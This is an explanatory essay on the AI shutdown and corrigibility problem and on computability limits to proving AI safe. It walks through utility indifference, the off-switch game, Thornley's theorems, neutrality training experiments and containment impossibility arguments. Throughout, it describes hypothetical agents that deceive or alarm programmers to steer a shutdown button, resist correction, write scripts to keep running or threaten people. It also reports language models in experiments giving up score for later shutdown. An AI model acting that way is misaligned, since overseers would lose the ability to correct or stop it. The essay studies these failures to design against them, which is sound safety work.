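An AI whose only goal is to be switched off works only while people can stop it from switching itself off. Many researchers would prefer an AI that does ordinary work and stops when somebody asks. They think it is better to prove that an AI will accept shutdown than to prove that it is benevolent, because people could then stop an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong, and nobody would have to define the human good in advance.

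Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called such an AI corrigible and set four minimum conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive the programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

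Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of penalising the AI for lying, blocking its shutdown button and so on. An AI whose goals conflict with its programmers' would still gain by misleading them, so it would look for ways to influence them that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to build a machine that looks for ways to harm its builders, even if the search is bound to fail. Adding penalties would be like fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

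The researchers concentrated on the shutdown problem, which is to design a competent agent that shuts down when asked and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the request. They wanted a model of correction simple enough to analyze mathematically, and did not expect to fit real AIs with the buttons in their equations.

### Making shutdown worth as much as work

In the model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores its normal work, and another, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. The simplest way to combine them is to use U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't.

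Suppose an agent values finished work at 10 and a proper shutdown at 2, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. If the agent doesn't interfere, it expects 6. If it lies to lower the chance to 10%, and the effort reduces the value of finished work to 9, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it lies. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown instead. It then expects 15 if it doesn't interfere, and 18.9 if it puts the same effort into alarming the programmers so that they press the button 90% of the time. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press it.

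Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adds a correction, f, that makes both cases equally valuable:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a), where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here a is the agent's first action, and E is the average value it expects. If the agent expects 10 from working and 2 from shutting down, f is 8, and a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10. The lie would then lose the agent a point and gain it nothing. Once the button is pressed, f is fixed, so the agent can do no better than shut down properly.

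Soares and colleagues proved that this agent will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press, but also that it will not give up any to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it is writing control software for the machinery on a building site. If the software ignores the shutdown button, the finished work is worth 10. Software that brings the machines to a safe halt takes slightly longer to write, so the work is worth 9.99. If the machines keep running after a press, U_S is −1,000. For the unsafe software, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent still expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 after a press. The safe software gives it 9.99 in either case, so it writes the unsafe software. A penalty of a million would not change its choice, because f offsets the whole penalty. For the same reason, the agent would make no effort to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its own code.

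The correction also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose its work will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only after heads, when the agent's work is worth 10, and f would make a press worth 10 as well. So the agent builds the arm, acting as if shutting down after bad news could prevent the bad news. If it couldn't build an arm, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news so that people would press the button.

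Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. The neglect of successors seemed harder to fix because it follows from the balancing itself. Armstrong's version avoids that neglect but leads agents to take bad gambles, as if they had false beliefs. U_S is also hard to write. An AI that stops its cranes as soon as somebody presses the button might endanger people nearby, but one that first dismantles a half-finished building has to keep running for hours or days.

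*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer that gives an agent a reason to protect the layer's main parts. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes" and tested it in a simulator. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman left open the question of how to make an agent fail gradually after a successful attack.

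### The off-switch game

Utility indifference treats a press of the button as a random event. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues published in 2017, treats it as information. The robot's goal in the game is to do what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

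Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real and allows the action only if it is good, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its switch alone, unlike an agent that is indifferent to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

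But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at a rate e in both cases, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 2 that the robot would get on average by acting without permission. A human who presses the button at random has an error rate of 0.5, which makes deferring worth only 1.

More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring to a human with error rate e is worth 10(p − e). Deferring beats acting only when e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will ignore a human who is wrong 2% of the time.

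| Chance that the action is good | Human error rate | Acting | Deferring | Switching off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | 0 | Defer |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 0 | Act |
| 99% | 2% | 9.8 | 9.7 | 0 | Act |
| 10% | 20% | −8 | −1 | 0 | Switch off |

In *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gave two reasons to doubt the argument for deferring. First, an AI might not value learning. The argument relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, which holds for agents that maximise expected utility and trust themselves to use the information properly. An AI trained by trial and error might do neither. Second, even an AI that values learning might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The error rate e is a simple case of this, since a press then shows only what the human chose, which may differ from what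 the human would have wanted with better information.

A robot's uncertainty about what people want has to match how much it knows. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would defer to them but could not pick a useful action to propose. As the robot learns more, it has less reason to defer.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. An AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and learns from experience what satisfies them, might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. If its programmers tried to stop it from drugging people, it would resist, because their complaints would be evidence about what satisfies people and would not change its goal. Uncertainty helps only with the questions the designers left open. If they made a mistake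 in how the AI should interpret the answers, the AI has no reason to let them correct the mistake.

### When a benevolent machine should switch itself off unasked

If the human makes no errors and waiting loses nothing, the robot never needs to switch itself off, because deferring is worth 10p, which is never negative. It should switch itself off when the action is probably harmful and the human's error rate is higher than p. In the table's last case, for example, the action has a 10% chance of being good, and a human who is wrong 20% of the time would approve it too often. If the human is perfect but p is still 10%, deferring is worth 1, so the robot should also switch itself off if waiting would lose more than that.

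The game is a narrow version of the joke about the benevolent machine, because the robot has only one possible action and switching itself off means not taking it. A working AI could reject a harmful action and do something else. Shutting down unasked would be the kindest choice only if everything else the AI could do, including sitting idle, were worse. That could happen if a thief were about to take control of it. The game also sets the value of being off at 0, which is wrong for a ventilator in use, because switching it off could harm the patient.

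### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game assumes an AI that wants what people want. In Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, the aim is to find out what happens without that assumption. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. For instance, these choices might make the chance of a press 50%, 10% and 90%. They change nothing else. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

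- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It does not care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
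- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

These assumptions imply the previous section's result that the agent interferes with the button unless it has no preference between staying on and being off. Interfering raises the chance of the outcome it prefers from 50% to 90%.

Another of Thornley's theorems shows how rare such a lack of preference is for an agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an AI that always prefers to discover more facts might find between zero and five before an early shutdown, and the same before a late one. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two with a late one, it must prefer four with an early shutdown to two with a late one. Of the 36 ways to pair an early result with a late one, the agent can lack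 a preference in at most six, so it has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30.

A third theorem concerns patience. A useful AI should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Thornley showed that if such an AI is indifferent to an extra step with no discoveries, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more, so designers cannot rely on the effort of tampering with the button to deter them.

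One could try to break the third assumption on the list by training an AI to dislike tampering with its button. Thornley doubted that anyone could be sure this had worked. An AI that has learned not to block the button physically might still make threats, build a decoy button or persuade another system to block the real one. An unusually large reward might also outweigh its dislike of tampering. Nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either failure.

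### Choosing at random between early and late shutdown

Thornley proposes making the AI's preferences incomplete. The AI should have preferences only between courses of events that end in shutdown at the same time. It prefers five facts to four when shutdown comes early in both cases, and likewise when it comes late in both. But it has no preference between a course of events with early shutdown and one with late shutdown, however many facts each includes.

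Thornley uses the term "preferential gap" for a lack of preference that remains when one option improves slightly. This differs from indifference. If you are exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra pound of pay for one should decide the matter, but people torn between two very different careers often remain torn after such a small raise. In Thornley's account, an agent prefers an option if it chooses it every time, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. The ideal AI would therefore choose a shutdown time at random and then do the best work it could in the time available.

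Thornley proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent is also neutral, which means that it never gives up value to shift probability between different shutdown times. Suppose an AI has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work worth 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work worth 9. The expected value of its work is 5.1. By spending time on a script that keeps it running, it could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then be worth only 1 or 7. An ordinary agent writes the script, because doing so raises the expected value to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5. A neutral agent doesn't, because its work would be worth less whether shutdown came early or late.

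### Training neutral agents

The reward function for training such agents penalizes them for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time. Thornley reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that it worked for simple agents moving around grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied it to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

An agent goes through the same situation many times in a row, 32 in these experiments. On run i, its reward is λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m, where c is its score on the task, m is the best possible score for the shutdown time it chose, n is the number of times it has already chosen that shutdown time, k is the number of available shutdown times, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two shutdown times, and the agent chose the early one on both of its first two runs. On the third run, the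 best possible score earns a reward of 0.9 with an early shutdown and about 1.11 with a late one. Over many runs, the agent gets the most reward by choosing each shutdown time equally often and scoring as high as it can on every run.

In the grid experiments, agents collected coins of different values before shutdown. Each grid contained a button that delayed shutdown, and the agents trained for 100 million steps. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same run length, to 1, for choosing two lengths equally often, and usefulness as the share of the best possible score for the chosen length. On grids they had not seen before, agents trained in the new way scored about 0.75 for neutrality with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The agents trained in the new way were also more useful, scoring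 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the conventionally trained agents. Cullen and colleagues suspected that choosing randomly had stopped the more useful agents from learning the training grids too exactly.

The original version, from April 2026, also reported nearly perfect neutrality for a language model. In October, the team announced that the order of the answer options had partly produced this result. The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has new experiments with four open models and options in random order. Each model trained on 2,048 prompts that described a task and offered a choice of shutdown times and qualities of work. On 500 new prompts, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality. A model that chose perfectly evenly would have scored about 0.90, because of the small number of answers per prompt. The models nearly always chose the better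 work.

A further test used situations like the one with the script, where the model could give something up to make late shutdown more likely. The training prompts had included no such choices. The "small gain" columns show a separate test in which making this trade raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points. A perfectly neutral model would score 0% throughout.

| Model | Paid for later shutdown, ordinary training | Paid, new training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
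|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved all four models in the right direction, but on the main test they still gave up score for later shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. Random answering could not have pushed Qwen's rate below 50%, so it does not explain the whole change. In at least 92% of cases, the models still rejected actions that lowered both their expected score and their score at each shutdown time. But they were answering short written questions that stated the scores and probabilities, and they faced no actual shutdown. The results therefore support the step from random choice to neutrality, but do not show that it would hold for an AI facing real consequences.

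The theory also has a gap, because the design does not guarantee that every helper the AI creates will shut down, as the fourth of Soares and colleagues' conditions requires. In the comments on the revised version, a defender of the method conceded that such an AI would create helpers if this improved its work at every possible shutdown time. Exact copies of the AI would also be neutral about shutdown, and the AI would not spend resources to keep its helpers secret, so people would probably notice them.

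### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of a request to stop. He gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when Thorstad tells him to. Thornley's agent compares being on with being off before anyone makes a request, so its preference at that point may not predict how it will respond to one.

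According to Thorstad, the shutdown request could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. In the off-switch game, if a human who is wrong 10% of the time says stop, the chance that the action is good falls from 60% to about 14%, and its expected value falls from 2 to about −7. Second, interfering with the button would now mean defying somebody. An agent that cares about people's wishes would care about that, which violates the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself.

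Thorstad is mainly concerned with AIs that might cause human extinction or something comparable. He notes that his dog is disobedient but "will not eat me". Similarly, he accepts that AIs will not always do what people want, but considers ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe a much more extreme failure.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction about real AI systems, but it does not refute the theorem, which applies to whatever preferences the agent has after hearing the request. If an AI cares only about the number of facts it discovers, learning that people are upset gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on AIs caring at least somewhat about human wishes, while the argument for danger assumes they don't. A dog that drops things on command may learn to eat them out of sight, and even an AI that obeys requests might similarly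 try to avoid receiving them.

Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have done well in training. For every such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, one can construct others that favour staying on, so shutdown is unlikely. Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons. Someone taught not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one, even if the training never mentioned albino snakes.

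Thorstad also objects that Thornley's remedy makes an agent perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before an early shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent chooses at random and averages 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues would give both agents a perfect score for usefulness, because each collects as many coins as it can before the shutdown time it chose. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the longer route. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely.

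Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They reply that an AI at work will seldom be able to choose its shutdown time outright and will usually face some chance of shutdown at each of many times. A neutral agent then has good reason to work well, whichever time turns out to be real. This removes the coin-flipping in many situations, but some of the safety tax remains. In the script example, a neutral agent gives up 0.4 points. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, it might also refuse to spend a minute recharging for a full day's work. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure the loss in future experiments.

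*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn almost any goal into a version that accepts correction "without sacrificing performance", which would avoid the tax altogether. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could reject corrections without penalty, and chooses on that basis. It then accepts any correction that arrives. Because its predictions already assume that it can reject corrections, it has nothing to gain by working to prevent them.

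### Nayebi's proofs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closest to the kind of proof people once wanted for friendliness. Its starting point is that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can switch itself off for a reward of zero, the agent can rewire its own rewards to a very high value, and some disasters carry a small positive reward by mistake.

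Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores, which are, in order of importance, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights ensure that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while deference has a weight of 43, truthfulness 22 and low impact 21. Deference is worth +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off, so waiting gains 86 points. The agent could lose at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for its impact and 20 for the task by waiting, or 85 in total, so it always waits.

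Nayebi proved that in one round of an off-switch game where neither side can see everything, the best policy is to defer, preserve the switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and then do the task as well as possible. This holds however often the human makes mistakes, whereas the robot in the original game stops deferring once the human is unreliable enough. The proof also rules out the benevolent machine in the joke, because an agent that switches itself off unasked loses as many points for deference as one that acts without permission.

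The proof shows that the agent will be corrigible, but Nayebi also proved that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, or beneficial without being corrigible. To show that people also benefit on average, he assumed that the human always switches the agent off when stopping looks better, and that being off is not harmful on average. The second assumption would not hold for an agent running a ventilator, because switching it off would harm the patient.

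Real systems would have to learn the five scores from data, and Nayebi allowed for errors in learning and planning. In one round, the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the largest error in the learned score. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3 at best. If both errors are 0.002, the sum is 0.01 and the chance of failure is at most about 2.3%. But the formula uses the largest error in any possible situation, so if the learned score is off by 0.2 in even one, the limit rises above 100% and guarantees nothing. A further theorem also limits the chance of failure for agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

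Whether this solves the shutdown problem depends on how well a machine can learn what counts as deferring, lying or doing irreversible harm. Nayebi called the revised version "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", and he treats that learning as an ordinary problem of collecting good data and judging behaviour accurately. Soares and colleagues would probably see the solution as a more sophisticated set of penalties. An agent that could score higher with a misleading statement that passes as true would still have a reason to look for one. Nayebi's proof rules out false statements under an exact definition of truth, but a learned definition could have gaps that a capable agent would find.

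Nayebi also showed that if an attacker can modify the agent in any way, no procedure can always determine whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. However, Nayebi showed that a check over a limited number of steps can be fast, with a small chance of error, and that its result can come with a cryptographic proof that keeps the agent's inner workings private. The result covers only those steps, so people would have to repeat the check for as long as the agent ran.

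## Whether computability theory rules out a proof of friendliness

Nayebi showed that no procedure can always tell whether a modified agent will stay corrigible. This result belongs to a family of theorems, begun in the 1930s, that limit what any program can determine about other programs. These theorems show that no single method can determine for every program whether it is safe, but they don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Several writers have nonetheless concluded from them that nobody can prove a powerful AI friendly.

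### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish running, or halt. Running the program doesn't always give the answer, because a program that is still running after a year might halt later or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If such an algorithm, H, existed, a programmer could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about at least one program.

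*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) extended the result from whether a program halts to whether it causes harm.

1. Take any program M, together with its input, and run it in isolation, so that it cannot affect anything outside the computer.
2. Add a harmful action after M, such as turning both lights at a crossroads green.
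3. If M halts, the combined program goes on to do the harm. If M never halts, the combined program never gets that far.
4. The combined program is therefore harmless exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could tell harmful programs from harmless ones in every case would also solve the halting problem, so there is no such algorithm.

Judging whether a short program is harmless can therefore be as hard as solving a famous problem in mathematics. Suppose M searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2. The combined program is harmless because there are no such numbers, but nobody could have proved it harmless until Andrew Wiles published a proof of the theorem in 1995, about 350 years after Fermat stated it.

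The difficulty comes from asking whether a program will *ever* do harm, because one can check whether it does harm in its first million steps by simulating them.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to harm and to any other property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check. But if friendliness depends only on behaviour, and some programs are friendly and others are not, then no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

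### Arguments that nobody can prove an AI friendly

In a 2006 blog post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, sketched an argument that an AI cannot be proved friendly. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites the post as *Unprovability of Friendly AI*. Ten years after the post, the blog Nintil reported that Legg had thought he had the outline of a proof but that it "wasn't solid".

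A reader of that blog reconstructed the argument roughly as follows. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents anyone from proving that. Legg had better support for the claim that an AI can't be proved powerful. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) showed that powerful prediction algorithms exist but must be very complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity, incompleteness limits what mathematicians can prove about them.

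The same reader pointed out that one could assume the AI is powerful and prove only that it is safe. This is a good answer. It may be very hard to prove that a chess program will beat every grandmaster, but much easier to prove that it will never move a bishop like a knight.

According to the slides *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Legg argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve physically, and Yudkowsky replied that he was only trying to prove its intentions. The slides include the objection that intentions must be physically implemented. That is true, but this limit on proof comes from the hardware and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

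Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether people could contain a superintelligent machine, which they defined as one that can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input. By containment, they meant having a strategy that stops the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They concluded that containment is impossible because any such strategy would have to separate harmful programs from harmless ones.

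The proof depends on the words "lets it act otherwise". A strategy that never lets the machine act would prevent all the harm it could do by acting, but would not count as containment under this definition. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that blocks all harm and nothing else, but not one that also blocks harmless actions. The AI in the joke, which switches itself off, is safely contained in the everyday sense.

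Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues more broadly, combining this theorem with four other limits, including Löb's theorem, to conclude that complete containment is fundamentally impossible and that people should put their resources into detecting and reducing risks instead. The advice may be sensible, but it does not need an impossibility proof. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Goertzel had raised a similar worry, but unpredictability alone does not rule out a proof of friendliness.

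Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a superintelligence can be controlled. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, he argues, and nobody has shown that this one is, even in principle. He also offers a proof that complete control and safety are incompatible, which begins with four ways a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!"

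- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to a gym, because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has followed the order. He objects to delegated control because a machine acting on the wishes of an improved humanity would impose values that present-day people do not share. He treats the other two types of control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety.

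The paradox proves that no machine can obey every possible order. But few people would want a machine to do that, and a specification can allow it to refuse. The crossroads computer could ignore the order "Disobey!" and still never show two green lights. The argument about delegated control is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating people's wishes, but it concerns what to specify, not whether a proof is possible.

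Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that even if somebody proved an AI safe, another person could copy the program, remove the safety measures and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. This is a strong reason to doubt that one AI proved safe would protect the world, but the argument assumes that such an AI could exist.

### Safety, trust and a program built to defeat its judge

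Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that, under their definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They consider systems that either solve a given problem or abstain, for instance by answering "don't know".

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
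- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest case, a system A checks whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. A always gives an answer, and gives the same one each time it checks the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G's own text. G runs forever if A's answer is "well-behaved" and halts at once otherwise.

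Suppose A is safe. It cannot answer "well-behaved", because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer, and G halts. G is therefore well-behaved, and anyone who trusts A can prove it with this short argument. But A can never answer "well-behaved" for G, so it does not meet the definition of AGI.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use randomness and to two other tasks, planning a series of moves and determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. Safety here means, for example, that programs given a 70% chance of halting do halt about 70% of the time.

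The human's advantage over A comes entirely from being allowed to assume that A is safe. A second machine that made the same assumption could also prove that G halts, although somebody could then build another program to defeat that machine. This argument differs from that of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who claimed that human minds can do mathematics that no machine can.

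"Safe" here means truthful, which is much narrower than friendly, and "AGI" requires a system to match people on every problem, including those designed around its weaknesses. A system that failed only on programs like G might still design medicines or run a power grid. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions might allow all three properties together. Their theorem is most useful for showing that a checker that is never wrong must sometimes answer "don't know" about a well-behaved program.

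### What the theorems leave open

The main reply to all these arguments turns on the difference between two statements:

- No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program is safe.
- Nobody can prove that this program is safe.

Turing and Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts or whether its behavior has some other nontrivial property. A designer who wants to prove an AI safe needs a proof for only one useful program, and can choose which program to write. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, after their own proof that no general test for alignment exists. They recommend starting from a few components with proved properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This method can produce an unlimited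 number of proved systems, though it excludes many other safe ones.

A checker for the crossroads could accept a program only if every instruction that turns a light green first confirms that the other light is red. As long as the hardware worked, it would never accept a dangerous program. It would also reject the harmless program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and turns both lights green if it finds one, but a crossroads doesn't need that program.

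People can prove a lot about particular programs without a general method, as the "busy beaver" contest shows. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting, and no algorithm can identify it for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues used the contest to show how hard even tiny programs are to analyse. When they wrote, there were about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had managed to prove run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof.

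Some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless. Let S be a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and consider a program that searches for a proof in S that 0 = 1 and does harm if it finds one. The program is harmless, but S cannot prove this, because S would then prove its own consistency, which no such set can do. One could add an axiom saying that S is consistent, but the larger set could not prove a similar program harmless. A designer can avoid this problem by not writing such programs.

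Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but thought it could not help with a superintelligence, which would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. These features do not by themselves prevent a proof. Suppose the crossroads computer also runs any program a visitor types in and displays the results. It can then carry out any calculation, and nobody can predict in general whether a visitor's program will halt. But as long as only a separate, proved piece of code can change the lights, the proof that they never both show green still holds for every visitor and input.

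Yudkowsky objected to impossibility claims on similar grounds. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about "every possible mind design", including human minds, some of which are kind and wish they were kinder. He added, "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He thought it more likely that the problem could be solved but that nobody would do so in time.

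The existence of kind people shows that kind minds are possible, but not that anyone can prove a mind is kind. Yudkowsky addressed proof more directly in another passage, where he wrote that an impossibility proof would have to show two things. The first is that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times while people know that its goals are stable and its total risk of failure is low. The second is that nobody can reliably tie those goals to the outcomes its programmers intended. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's theorem shows either one.

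If friendliness meant only doing no harm, a program that halts at once would already be the counterexample Yudkowsky asked for, at least where nobody depends on the machine. But nobody has produced one that is also highly capable and beneficial. A strict checker might reject every AI that anyone would want to use, since today's large neural networks are trained rather than built around a proof. Computability theory does not settle how many useful AIs such a checker would reject, so the people trying to design these systems would have to find out.

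### Machines that are sure to halt

Melo and colleagues propose that every AI should be certain to halt. They begin with a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They assume that a correct judge already exists, so the remaining question is whether the AI always satisfies it.

A simple neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always halts. If inputs are always L bits long, there are 2^L of them. One can run the network on each, give every result to the judge, and learn for certain whether the network is aligned. Rice's theorem does not apply because there are finitely many inputs and the network halts on all of them.

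An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of ordinary text, gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases. A computer that checked a billion billion cases a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. Melo and colleagues accept that this is hopeless in practice and suggest dividing the inputs into regions where the network follows a simple linear rule, then checking each region. They would like designers to keep the number of cases to something like 2⁸⁰, which is still about 10²⁴.

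Their more practical suggestion is to have the judge check each output as the network produces it, rather than checking the network in advance. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one known to be acceptable. The final output then always satisfies the judge, and the check adds only one calculation per answer. The network has to halt, because the judge cannot check an answer that never arrives. This works for a DNA machine, where the judge can be a list of permitted sequences. For a friendly AI, the judge would have to recognise whatever is good for humanity, so the whole difficulty becomes how to specify the judge.

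Halting on every input is not enough to make the exhaustive check possible. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, runs some other program M for n steps, and does harm if M has finished by then. It halts for every n, but it is harmless for every n exactly when M never halts, so deciding whether it is harmless requires deciding whether M halts. Melo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the input. A fixed limit on running time also works, because a program that stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols.

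Such limits are easy to lose when a model becomes part of a larger system. A language model writes one piece of text after another until it produces a marker that ends the answer, and developers usually impose a maximum length in case it never does. An AI agent runs the model repeatedly, often with no limit on the number of rounds. Some developers also make a model reason longer by suppressing the end marker and inserting the word "Wait". Melo and colleagues would add a counter for the whole system that forces it into one of a few final states, perhaps 32, which experts could examine one by one. The counter would have to keep its count across restarts, since an agent that stops every night and resumes from its saved memory every morning is still one long-running program.

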